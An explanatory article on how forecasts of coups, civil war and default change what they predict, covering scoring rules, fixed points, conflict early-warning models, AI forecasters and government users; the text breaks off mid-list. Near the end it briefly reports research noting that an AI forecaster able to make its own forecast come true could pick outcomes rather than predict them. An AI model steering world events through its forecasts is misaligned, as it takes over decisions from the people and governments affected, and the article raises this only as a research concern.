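# When forecasts of state instability change what they predict: evidence, scoring and the use of AI by governments

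## How can a forecast of instability change what it forecasts?

Political forecasters estimate how likely a country is to suffer a coup, a civil war, mass unrest or a debt default. Officials and investors act on these estimates, and their actions can make the event more or less likely. Social scientists have argued about this effect since the 1920s, at first over economic forecasts and more recently over machine-learning models.

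Suppose a foreign ministry receives an assessment that a neighbouring country has a 60% chance of state collapse within a year. The official in charge of the ministry's development loans reads it and stops renewing them. The head of the mediation unit flies out to talk to the president and his main rival. An intelligence liaison officer passes the number to the neighbour's interior minister, who arrests forty opposition organisers that weekend. Whether or not the state collapses within the year, the ministry cannot tell from the outcome whether 60% was a fair estimate when it arrived, because people acting on it have since changed the danger.

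### The events and the numbers

Forecasters must define what counts as "instability" before they can put a useful number on it. The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep a worldwide list of coup attempts since 1950. They include any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive, and they count it as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. They tentatively added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and promised to report the outcome within a week.

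In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) counted a conflict as a civil war only if fighting that involved state forces killed at least 1,000 people, at a rate of at least 100 a year. They dated the onset to the first year with 100 deaths, so an onset may become certain only long after it has happened. Their research, for a task force that the CIA funds, also covered "adverse regime changes". Most of these were sharp turns from democracy towards authoritarian rule, but the category also includes the collapse of central authority, as in Somalia in the early 1990s. Between 1955 and 2003 they found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 1.9%. The ministry's 60% is therefore more than thirty times the average risk, and that average covers every kind of instability they counted, not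 just collapse.

Default is more common. The Bank of Canada (2025), which keeps a database with the Bank of England, counts a government as in default when it interrupts scheduled payments or seeks to renegotiate its debt. By that definition, 86 governments were in default in 2024. Many forecasters of instability care about a narrower set, the new defaults that come with political stress, such as when a cabinet cannot raise taxes without riots. Because a request to renegotiate counts as default, whether a default occurs depends partly on a decision by a government that may have read the forecast.

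Mass unrest is the most loosely defined of these categories. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* listed more than 113 significant antigovernment protests, in more than 69 countries, in the twelve months to February 2026. The list includes a Belgian strike against austerity that no one expected to bring down the state. A forecaster of unrest has to specify how many people will protest, for how long, and with what demand.

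A probability forecast states how likely an event of this sort is to happen by a deadline, as a number between 0 and 1. One test is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If analysts give 30% to each of fifty countries and are well calibrated, the event should happen in about fifteen of them. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so no one can check it from the ministry's single 60% forecast.

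The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast that a state will collapse scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it collapses and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it survives. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Analysts who believe the probability is 60% get their best expected score by reporting 60%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the guarantee that honest reporting scores best assumes the forecast has no effect on the event. That assumption was safe enough for Brier, because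 weather forecasts do not change the weather.

### The response function

A forecast is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if it makes that outcome more likely. For example, if the risk of collapse would have been 20% without a forecast but is 40% once everyone has acted on it, the forecast added 20 percentage points. A forecast is self-defeating, or "self-negating", if it makes the predicted outcome less likely, such as by lowering the risk from 50% to 30%. A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. If analysts forecast a 60% risk and thereby raised the actual risk from 20% to 40%, their forecast was self-fulfilling but still 20 points too high.

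The response function, f(p), gives the true chance of the event once people have received the forecast p. In a hypothetical country that relies on short-term loans, a higher forecast makes more lenders leave, and the risk of collapse rises according to f(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p. In a second hypothetical country, neighbours respond to every warning with money and mediators, so a higher forecast lowers the risk, and f(p) = 0.60 − 0.5p.

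| Forecast p | True chance with nervous lenders | True chance with helpful neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 100% | 60% | 10% |

A forecast of 20% is exactly right once nervous lenders have reacted to it, and a forecast of 40% is exactly right once helpful neighbours have. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, and at least one fixed point exists under mild conditions.

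The top row gives the risk after analysts have announced 0%. That announcement reassures lenders, and neighbours send no money. The risk with no forecast is different, because readers without a forecast rely on their own guess. If that guess is 20%, the risk is 20% in the country with nervous lenders and 50% in the country with helpful neighbours, which were the starting points in the arithmetic above.

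Response functions can be nonlinear. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the paper before deciding whether to withdraw. In their formula, a forecast of 30% gives a true chance of just under 25%, and a forecast of 75% gives about 77%. A ministry has no such formula for a real country. It issues one forecast and observes whether the event happens, which gives it very little data for estimating the response function.

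### Who reads it, and what they can do

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private from public predictions in 1954. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, explains that private predictions have no causal power, while public ones can alter the course of events. An analyst's unshared estimate is private, for example, and a credit-rating announcement is public. Intelligence assessments fit neither category well, because they are secret but the few people who read them command troops, budgets and police.

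Examples from outside politics suggest that unpublished forecasts can change what they predict, as public ones can. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a high predicted chance of death, who then dies. They may also arrange extra care for a discharged patient who is predicted to be likely to return, and the patient stays well. In each case, the forecast only has to reach whoever controls the loan or the treatment.

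The number of people who see a forecast therefore matters less than what those people can do. A secret forecast cannot set off public reactions such as bank runs or protests, but a cabinet or security service can still act on it alone. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the forecast afterwards.

A forecast of instability can make instability more likely by alarming investors. Most governments repay old debt with new borrowing. If bondholders start to think a state is unstable, they sell its bonds or demand higher interest, the next round of borrowing costs more, and the finance ministry has to cut spending or miss a payment. Either can lead to protests. An early warning can also reduce the risk, by prompting the government to seek easier terms from its creditors while it still has something to offer them.

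Foreign governments have the widest choice of responses. They can send mediators, emergency aid or peacekeepers. They can also evacuate their citizens, suspend aid because they expect it to be stolen, or build ties with the general they expect to win, all of which weaken the government in office. The threatened government may raise soldiers' pay, make concessions or arrest people, and arrests can end a protest movement or enlarge it.

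A government's opponents also read forecasts. A colonel considering a coup needs other officers to join, and each will join only if he expects enough of the others to. A credible public forecast that the government will fall gives all of them reason at once to think that the others' loyalty is wavering. It may also persuade some opponents to wait for a collapse that never comes. Ordinary residents may leave. *Predictive peacebuilding*, a briefing from GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tracks emerging science, gives the example of a war prediction that makes local people flee, which raises tensions and sets off the conflict.

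These reactions feed one another. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks a bank run into steps in which each withdrawal gives the next depositor more reason to think the bank insolvent. In a state, the steps pass from one group to another, as when bond sales weaken the currency, bread prices rise, crowds gather, police shoot and donors leave. The response function is the net result of all these reactions. It can be nearly flat even where the forecast has had large effects, if the mediators prevented about as much trouble as the arrests caused.

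### Effect and information

Countries with high forecasts of instability break down more often than countries with low ones, usually because the analysts had noticed signs of trouble. The correlation is therefore not evidence of performativity. Biggs illustrates the distinction with a teacher who believes a pupil is gifted, and whose pupil then does well. The belief may have led the teacher to teach her better and so produced the good results, or the teacher may have merely noticed a gift that would have produced them anyway. Biggs's test is to change only the belief. If the result would then have been different, the belief was a cause.

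For the ministry, the test is to compare what happens in a country after the assessment arrives with what would have happened there, from the same morning, if it had never arrived. Suppose analysts give 60% to one country and 5% to another, and the true chances, after all reactions, are 40% and 5%. The true chances differ by 35 points. If the first country's risk would have been 20% with no forecast, and the forecast for the second changed nothing, then the first country's forecast added 20 of those points, and the other 15 would have existed without it.

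Nobody observes the 20%. Experimenters have told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, had unusual promise, and then measured how those pupils did, but no one is going to run a similar experiment by sending ministries random warnings of civil war. Biggs describes a substitute from banking history, where researchers check whether a bank's accounts and outside economic shocks predict its failure, and treat panic as a plausible explanation for failures they cannot predict. This method is weak because those failures may also be due to anything the researchers didn't measure. It is harder still to isolate a forecast's effect on a state because analysts and investors follow the same news, so capital that leaves a country the week after a bad forecast might have left without it.

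### Where the idea came from

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, much of it a reaction to the business-cycle charts then coming out of Harvard. He thought an economy too complex for the regular patterns the Harvard forecasters hoped to find. His deeper objection, quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared forecasters and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each endlessly trying to guess what the other expects him to do. He also held, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, that forecasts of natural events do not have this problem. Morgenstern was right about the mechanism but overstated its result, since both columns of the table above contain a forecast that still comes true after it is published.

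Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert Merton described and named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He gave the example of an imaginary bank in 1932 that was sound until a rumour of insolvency spread. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and by the end of the next day the bank was insolvent. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, but he also described two governments that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms against the other, which helps to bring the war about. He mentioned the reverse pattern, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

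Merton's definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires the prophecy to be false at the outset. Biggs relaxes this to "false or arbitrary" but adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening. A performative forecast needs neither condition. Officials may issue a well-founded warning, knowing exactly how lenders will react, and still raise the risk of instability.

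Merton noted that the prophet in such cases will point to the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a version of this problem to machine learning, where engineers usually respond to a model's growing errors by retraining it on newer data. If people have been acting on the model's predictions, the newer data already reflect the results of those actions. Perdomo (2025) has since proved, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that a learning algorithm can reach calibrated predictions even under this kind of feedback, though those predictions may be undesirable.

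## Who forecasts state instability with AI, how accurate are they, and who reads them?

Most machine forecasts of instability come from statistical models that political scientists and economists rerun every week or month. Most of these models forecast violence rather than coups or defaults. More recently, AI companies have entered forecasting contests with general language models, which will give a probability for any question with a deadline.

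### The main systems

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts deaths in conflicts that involve a state. According to PRIO, it uses data on past violence, the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. It also estimates the probability that a country will have at least 25 battle deaths in a given month, according to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Anyone can download the results from Uppsala University and its partners.

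ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province and country. ACLED's *CAST methodology* sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle, so CAST can forecast a rise in skirmishes that VIEWS would hardly register.

Economists at conflictforecast.org try to predict violence before it starts. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, describe how they sort newspaper articles into topics by computer and use shifts in coverage as a warning sign. One of the two outcomes they forecast, according to Conflict Forecast's *The Project*, is a country's move from no deaths in a month to at least one.

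The oldest and simplest of these models comes from the Political Instability Task Force, the CIA-funded group behind the work of Goldstone and colleagues. The model's four inputs are the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries are at war, and whether the state discriminates against a minority.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a language-model forecaster as usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The program may make the model search the news, split the question into parts and combine several estimates.

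| System | What it forecasts | How far ahead | Main data | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Battle deaths by country, and by small area in Africa and the Middle East | 36 months | Past violence, economy, climate, institutions | Yes |
| CAST | Violent events by province and country | Six four-week periods | Past events, population, infant mortality, institutions | Partly; some result files are restricted |
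| conflictforecast.org | Outbreaks of violence in over 170 countries | 3 and 12 months | Past deaths, newspaper text | Yes |
| Task force model | Civil war or adverse regime change | Two years | The four inputs above | The 2010 model is |
| Language models | Any question with a deadline | Depends on the question | News, statistics, market prices | Varies by company |

### From a news report to an alert

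Researchers at the German armed forces' university in Munich built a pipeline for a forecasting contest that VIEWS organised. They published it in full in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026).

1. Staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program read news reports and record each deadly event, with its date, its place and a best estimate of the deaths.
2. The modellers divide Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 km across, and add up the deaths in each square for every month since 1990. In an average month fewer than 0.4% of the squares have any.
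3. They add other facts about each square, such as its population, natural resources, climate and recent violence.
4. They train a separate model for each lead time from 3 to 14 months. To forecast December 2018 with data that ends in October 2017, they can train only on months up to August 2016, because that is the last month whose outcome fourteen months later they already know.
5. One algorithm estimates the chance of any deaths in a square. A second, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many there would be.
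6. The program combines the two estimates into a set of simulated outcomes. If the chance of any deaths is 10%, then 900 of 1,000 simulated outcomes are zeros and 100 are positive numbers.

If 40 of those 100 positive numbers are 25 or higher, the chance of at least 25 deaths is 4%. Simulated outcomes for a whole country give a country-month probability in the same way.

Someone has to decide how high a forecast probability must be to trigger an alert, and lowering that threshold catches more wars but raises more false alarms. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) model a decision maker who picks the number of interventions that minimises the combined cost of conflict and intervention. If a mediation mission costs €1 million and halves the chance of a war that would cost €100 million, it is worth sending at any risk above 2%. A ministry using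 that threshold will act on many warnings about wars that would never have happened. The pipeline has no variable for how officials responded to earlier warnings, although the deaths in its training data already reflect those responses.

### How accurate the conflict models are

These conflicts cause no deaths in 87% of country-months, so a forecaster who always answers "zero" is right 87% of the time. Any serious test therefore compares a model with simple rules. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, in which 13 teams submitted 24 models. Using data up to April 2024, the teams forecast a range of possible death counts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 as if they did not know what had happened. The main score extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. One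 of the simple rules uses a country's last twelve monthly death counts as the forecast.

Rules like this are hard to beat. In the previous VIEWS contest, most models lost to a forecast of "no change". In the newer contest, the Munich team beat the simple rules with few exceptions, but by very small margins. Mittermaier and colleagues attribute the small margins to the huge number of zeros, which leaves little room for scores to differ. Their simulations suggest that the gains are real, and their models led clearly in the countries and years that had any violence.

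VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. This is a modest achievement, because wars tend to last and the previous year's list would also have got many right. Its death counts are less reliable than its rankings. For 2026 it projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half of the 59,600 already recorded for 2025 when PRIO announced the forecast. PRIO says VIEWS tends to be cautious, but it can also predict too much violence at a smaller scale. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports that, for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, and only 7 squares reached that level. A rival model predicted 8 such squares.

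Much of these models' accuracy comes from data on recent violence. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, found that models using only this data matched or beat more complex ones across several countries. Adding facts about a country that change slowly often did not improve the forecasts, and sometimes made them worse. They argue that fighting comes in bursts and leads to more fighting, so the most recent fighting is the best predictor of what comes next. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, found a similar pattern in communal violence in West Africa. Data on climate and government improved a forecast that had no record of past violence, but the improvement disappeared once they added that record.

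Government and climate may still matter to war. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025), whose neural network also uses only past violence, suggests that killings stand in for causes that nobody measures well, such as the collapse of local authority. If so, a recent death toll would already contain most of what data on government and climate could add.

The models are weakest for countries at peace, which have no recent death toll. Mueller and Rauh call the first outbreak of violence in a peaceful country the "hard problem" because the baseline risk is so low, and they looked for earlier signs in more than four million newspaper articles. Mittermaier and colleagues write that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will start.

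Because instability is rare, even a model with high accuracy can also give mostly false warnings. Goldstone and colleagues reported that the task force model distinguished unstable countries from stable ones with over 80% accuracy, two years ahead. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of each group. At the average instability rate of 1.9%, it would flag about 15 of the 19 country-years in every 1,000 that lead to instability, but also about 196 of the 981 that stay stable. Only about 7% of its warnings would come before a breakdown. That is still nearly four times the average risk, which may justify a closer look at a flagged country.

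### Language models against people

Older language models forecast state instability poorly without help. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether conflict would escalate in 660 cases from 22 countries. Llama answered yes in every case from the countries that English-language media cover least. GPT-4o answered no in every case from the countries they cover most, so it missed all five escalations there. A simple regression on eleven measures from the preceding period did better than either model, without using any information about which country each case came from. Nemkova concludes that the two models were labelling countries rather than forecasting events.

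The systems that compete in 2026 are much stronger. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench includes questions made from ACLED's conflict data and questions from prediction markets. On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

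The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and machines on the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had also won the platform's open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time.

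Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that language models have caught up with human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* reports that the models have not matched its forecasters in its client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters have won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which was no longer true by spring 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, judged in August that language models were close to the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

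These contests mix politics with many other subjects, so a system's average score may be a poor guide to its skill at forecasting coups. A single successful forecast is even weaker evidence. On February 19, 2026, the AI system Vico gave an 89% chance that the United States would take action against Iran by March 31, and the attack came on February 28. *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* (Bedő, 2026) presents this as a striking success, but nobody can judge it without Vico's other forecasts, and many people may also have thought on February 19 that US action was likely.

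Agencies have a reason to use these systems even if they are only as good as people. A director of the forecasting initiative at RAND, a research organisation, estimates that human forecasters would need months to produce a first set of forecasts for all the topics and regions RAND tracks, let alone update them (quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). A language model can redo the whole set far more often, and many ministries could end up reading forecasts from the same model.

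### Government readers

The German foreign ministry is among the best-documented users. It paid for the VIEWS challenge, as noted in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024). The organisers gave seats on the scoring committee to a member of the ministry's early-warning unit, Preview, and an official from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. The UN's regional commission for Western Asia paid to extend VIEWS to the Middle East in 2021, and VIEWS's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) also lists funding from the British foreign office. The European Union has its own model, the Global Conflict Risk Index, which helps its officials choose countries for closer study.

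Public documents show who pays for the forecasts much more clearly than what decisions anyone has based on them. Hegre and colleagues write that governments and international organisations put such forecasts on the "dashboards" their officials consult, and that officials use them to push for prevention or, "more realistically", to prepare for the consequences of a war. The forecast for 2026 gave officials reason to prepare. VIEWS had more than doubled its projection for Sudan within a month, and Hegre called this a warning bell for anyone working on the country. OCHA's information service, ReliefWeb, passed the forecast on to aid workers, who can move food and staff but have little power to stop the fighting.

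Armies also want much shorter-term warnings. In 2019 American officers in Afghanistan began developing Raven Sentry, an AI system that warned of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr described the system in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. Raven Sentry combined records of past attacks with weather, news, social media and commercial satellite images, and by October 2020 it was about 70% accurate. It shut down when American forces withdrew in 2021. A commander who received a warning could reinforce the town and prevent the attack, making the forecast wrong.

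### The dispute over the American score

In September 2026 the task force's model became the subject of a public argument about the United States. On September 13 Armitage (2026), in *Scored on the CIA's Instability Model*, placed the country in the "highest-risk category for civil war, coup, or collapse" and argued that the case for leaving the union was growing stronger. The next day the fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the claim "Mixed" in *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026). It reported that the CIA funds the model and that the United States met its highest-risk criteria in 2020, but that academics, not the CIA, had done the scoring. Armitage had explained in his post, though not in its headline, that the law bars the agency from studying the United States and that he had scored the country himself.

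The score began as a judgement by the Center for Systemic Peace, a research group in Virginia that rates countries from −10 for a full dictatorship to +10 for a full democracy. In 2016 it reclassified American political competition as "factional", which cut the country's rating from +10 to +8. The center wrote that this change put the United States at high risk of instability under the task force's model. In 2020 the center lowered the rating to +5, just under its threshold for democracy. That downgrade spread online in January 2021 under headings such as *USA Downgraded from Democracy to Anocracy*. An anocracy is a mixture of democracy and dictatorship.

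Armitage treats the +5 as the last score. The Center has since published a score of +8 for 2021, which made the country a democracy again, and a score of 0 from January 20, 2025, which it describes as a "cusp of autocracy". It also records a successful coup on that day, when a president was inaugurated. This would not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, which requires an illegal attempt to remove the sitting executive. The US government stopped funding the Center in February 2020, after a task force consultant wrote an algorithm to produce the ratings automatically.

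"High risk" also sounds more alarming than the numbers behind it. By the arithmetic above, about 7% of the countries the model flags go on to break down. Regime type is only one of the model's inputs. Another is whether at least four neighbouring countries are at war, which cannot apply to the United States because it has only two land neighbours. Bloomberg analysts who followed the task force's approach put the chance of serious civil unrest in the United States at 2.9%, the third-highest figure among the largest economies, 112.ua reported. Someone who read only Armitage's headline could reasonably have concluded that American intelligence expected the country to collapse.

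### Why trusted forecasts have larger effects

People act on a forecast to the extent that they believe it. In the previous section's example of a country with nervous lenders, a forecast of 60% raised the risk of collapse from 20% to 40%, but only because the lenders believed it completely. If they instead gave the forecast a weight of one tenth and their own guess of 20% a weight of nine tenths, they would estimate the risk at 24%, and the actual risk would rise to just 22%.

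A good record is the legitimate way to earn that trust. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Investors who believe stories like this have good reason to trade on such a system's next forecast, even one about a government's ability to pay its debts. A famous name can have the same effect without any record, as the name "CIA" did for a score the agency never produced.

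Readers also carry their trust in a model over from one kind of question to another. Conflict models gained much of their reputation from forecasts of wars already under way, and language models gained theirs from forecasts on all kinds of questions. A finance minister who reads that a peaceful country has a 60% chance of collapse will probably trust that number as much as the model's other forecasts, although forecasters are worst at predicting first outbreaks of conflict.

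## Can a published forecast still come true?

An accurate public forecast exists as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events* for the price of a commodity that producers expect to rise or fall because of a forecast. Herbert Simon proved it in a separate paper the same year for elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both papers answered Morgenstern, who thought that publishing an economic forecast was enough to make it wrong.

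For a one-off event such as a coup, an accurate forecast means a fixed point of the response function.

### Why an accurate forecast exists

The proof for a single forecast is simple enough to draw. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the true chance runs up the side, both from 0% to 100%. The response function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. The true chance equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

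At the left edge the forecast is 0%, and the true chance cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100%, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it in their account of Simon's argument, the pencil cannot get across without touching the diagonal or leaving the paper. Any point where the curve touches the diagonal is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, gives the same conclusion for forecasts of many quantities at once, such as the risks of ten neighbouring countries.

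The theorem also refutes sceptics' older objection that a forecaster who corrects for readers' reaction will provoke a new reaction, correct for that, and never finish. Suppose the response function is f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 70% and corrects one step at a time will alternate between 70% and 30% forever. But a forecaster who solves p = 1 − p before publishing can announce 50% and be right the first time.

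The assumption of continuity can fail, because some reactions are all or nothing. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an economy that is otherwise well behaved.

### Correcting a self-defeating forecast

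In the country with helpful neighbours, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p and the fixed point is 40%.

Suppose the analysts don't know this formula, but learn the true risk after each forecast and publish it as their next forecast. They start at 60%. Neighbours send money and mediators, and the risk falls to 30%. The analysts publish 30%, the neighbours relax, and the risk rises to 45%. The analysts publish 45%, and their next forecasts are 37.5%, 41.3% and 39.4%. The distance from 40% halves each time, because each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point.

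Real analysts learn only whether the state collapsed. Even if they could issue the same forecast for 100 similar countries, the share that collapsed would typically differ from the true risk by four or five percentage points by chance alone. By the time they had seen enough cases, the neighbours might have changed how they respond.

The alternative is to work out the fixed point in advance, which requires a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation in it, including how far producers will believe the forecast. The accurate forecast changes with the degree of belief. If the helpful neighbours give the forecast a weight of one tenth and their own guess of 20% a weight of nine tenths, the response function becomes f(p) = 0.51 − 0.05p and the fixed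 point moves from 40% to about 49%. Analysts who publish 40% because they expect full belief will be nine points too low.

Analysts who are unsure how readers will react may do best with a biased forecast. Suppose the risk would be 60% without a forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers it by either 0.2 or 0.8 points, with equal probability. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then about 38%, although the risk that follows it averages 41%. The lower forecast has a smaller expected error because it provokes a smaller reaction, which makes the resulting risk less uncertain. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that, in general, a forecaster minimizing squared error should correct fully for a reaction they know exactly, which leaves the forecast unbiased, but should accept some bias to reduce variance when the reaction is uncertain.

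### A run on a state

Some response functions have several fixed points, and then the theorem gives no guidance on which to publish. The bank-run formula of Oesterheld and colleagues is an example, and it works equally well for a government that has to refinance short-term bonds every month. Let p be the published chance that lenders will desert the government and force it to default within the year. The true chance is

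f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is accurate if published. The true chance is lower than the forecast between 10% and 60%, because readers find the number reassuring, and higher than the forecast between 60% and 90%. The table shows the forecasts of two teams of analysts who repeatedly publish the latest true chance as their next forecast.

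| Number of revisions | Team that starts at 55% | Team that starts at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 54% | 66% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

The teams' forecasts start ten points apart and end nearly eighty points apart, even though the government, its debts and its lenders are the same. The slope of the response function explains why. Near 10%, a one-point error in the forecast moves the true chance by 0.4 points, so errors shrink with each revision. Near 90%, it moves the true chance by 0.64 points, so errors shrink more slowly. Near 60%, it moves the true chance by more than 1.2 points, so each revision takes the forecast further from that level.

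If the response function is smooth, more than one published forecast can be accurate only if, somewhere on the curve, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the risk by more than one point. In the simpler example of the country with nervous lenders, each extra point of forecast adds only half a point of risk, so 20% is the only accurate forecast. An effect larger than one point is plausible when lenders watch each other, as depositors do in a bank run.

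Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits, as are donors that send aid only when they expect other donors not to. When a group has enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. The forecaster does not need to know how much people believe the forecast, because people revise their expectations after each mistake.

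If nearly everyone is a tracker and everyone believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast is possible. In the run on a state, an analyst who stays silent may have no way to tell whether lenders will settle on calm or panic, but one whom every lender believes can publish either 10% or 90% and be right. The analyst is then limited by credibility rather than knowledge, and choosing between the two numbers is closer to making policy than to forecasting. Oesterheld and colleagues write that, ideally, a very capable AI forecaster would not think about how to influence the world at all. Failing that, they say, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. Accuracy gives it no reason to do so, because the Brier score rates the 10% and 90% forecasts equally.

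### When readers act at a threshold

Many ministries act only when a forecast reaches a set level. Suppose a country's risk of civil war is 60%, but its neighbours will send peacekeepers if the published forecast is 50% or more. The peacekeepers would cut the risk to 10%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because the risk is 60% after any forecast below 50% and 10% after any other. The pencil proof doesn't apply here because the curve jumps over the diagonal.

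Analysts who revise their forecast after each miss will publish 60%, then 10%, then 60% again, and be wrong by 50 percentage points every time. Perdomo and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely as engineers keep retraining it.

The analysts can do better by randomising. Suppose they face many such countries and publish 49% for 78% of them and 50% for the other 22%. The average forecast is 49.2%. War breaks out in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 49.0% overall, so the forecasts are calibrated on average. (If the lower forecast is even closer to 50%, the right split approaches 80 to 20.)

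This is a weak kind of calibration. The forecasts look accurate when rounded to the nearest 10%, but checking the 49% and 50% forecasts separately shows that both are badly off. The analysts are also, in effect, choosing at random which countries receive peacekeepers.

If the analysts don't know exactly where the threshold lies, the jump becomes a slope. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The true risk, averaged over that uncertainty, then falls steadily from 60% to 10% as the published forecast rises from 40% to 60%, and a forecast of about 46% would be accurate. But the analysts won't reach it by correcting their forecast step by step, because the slope is −2.5 and each correction overshoots by more than the last. If they start at 46.0%, they will publish 45%, 47.5%, 41%, 57%, 18%, 60% and 10%, and then alternate between 60% and 10% as before.

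### From single forecasts to models

A modern early warning system is a model that uses one set of parameters to forecast for every country. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the distribution map, D(θ), to describe what happens when people react to such a model. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The data include both the outcomes and the model's inputs, since a government may make its published statistics look better once it knows that a model uses them. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

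They then define two ways in which a model can be best:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
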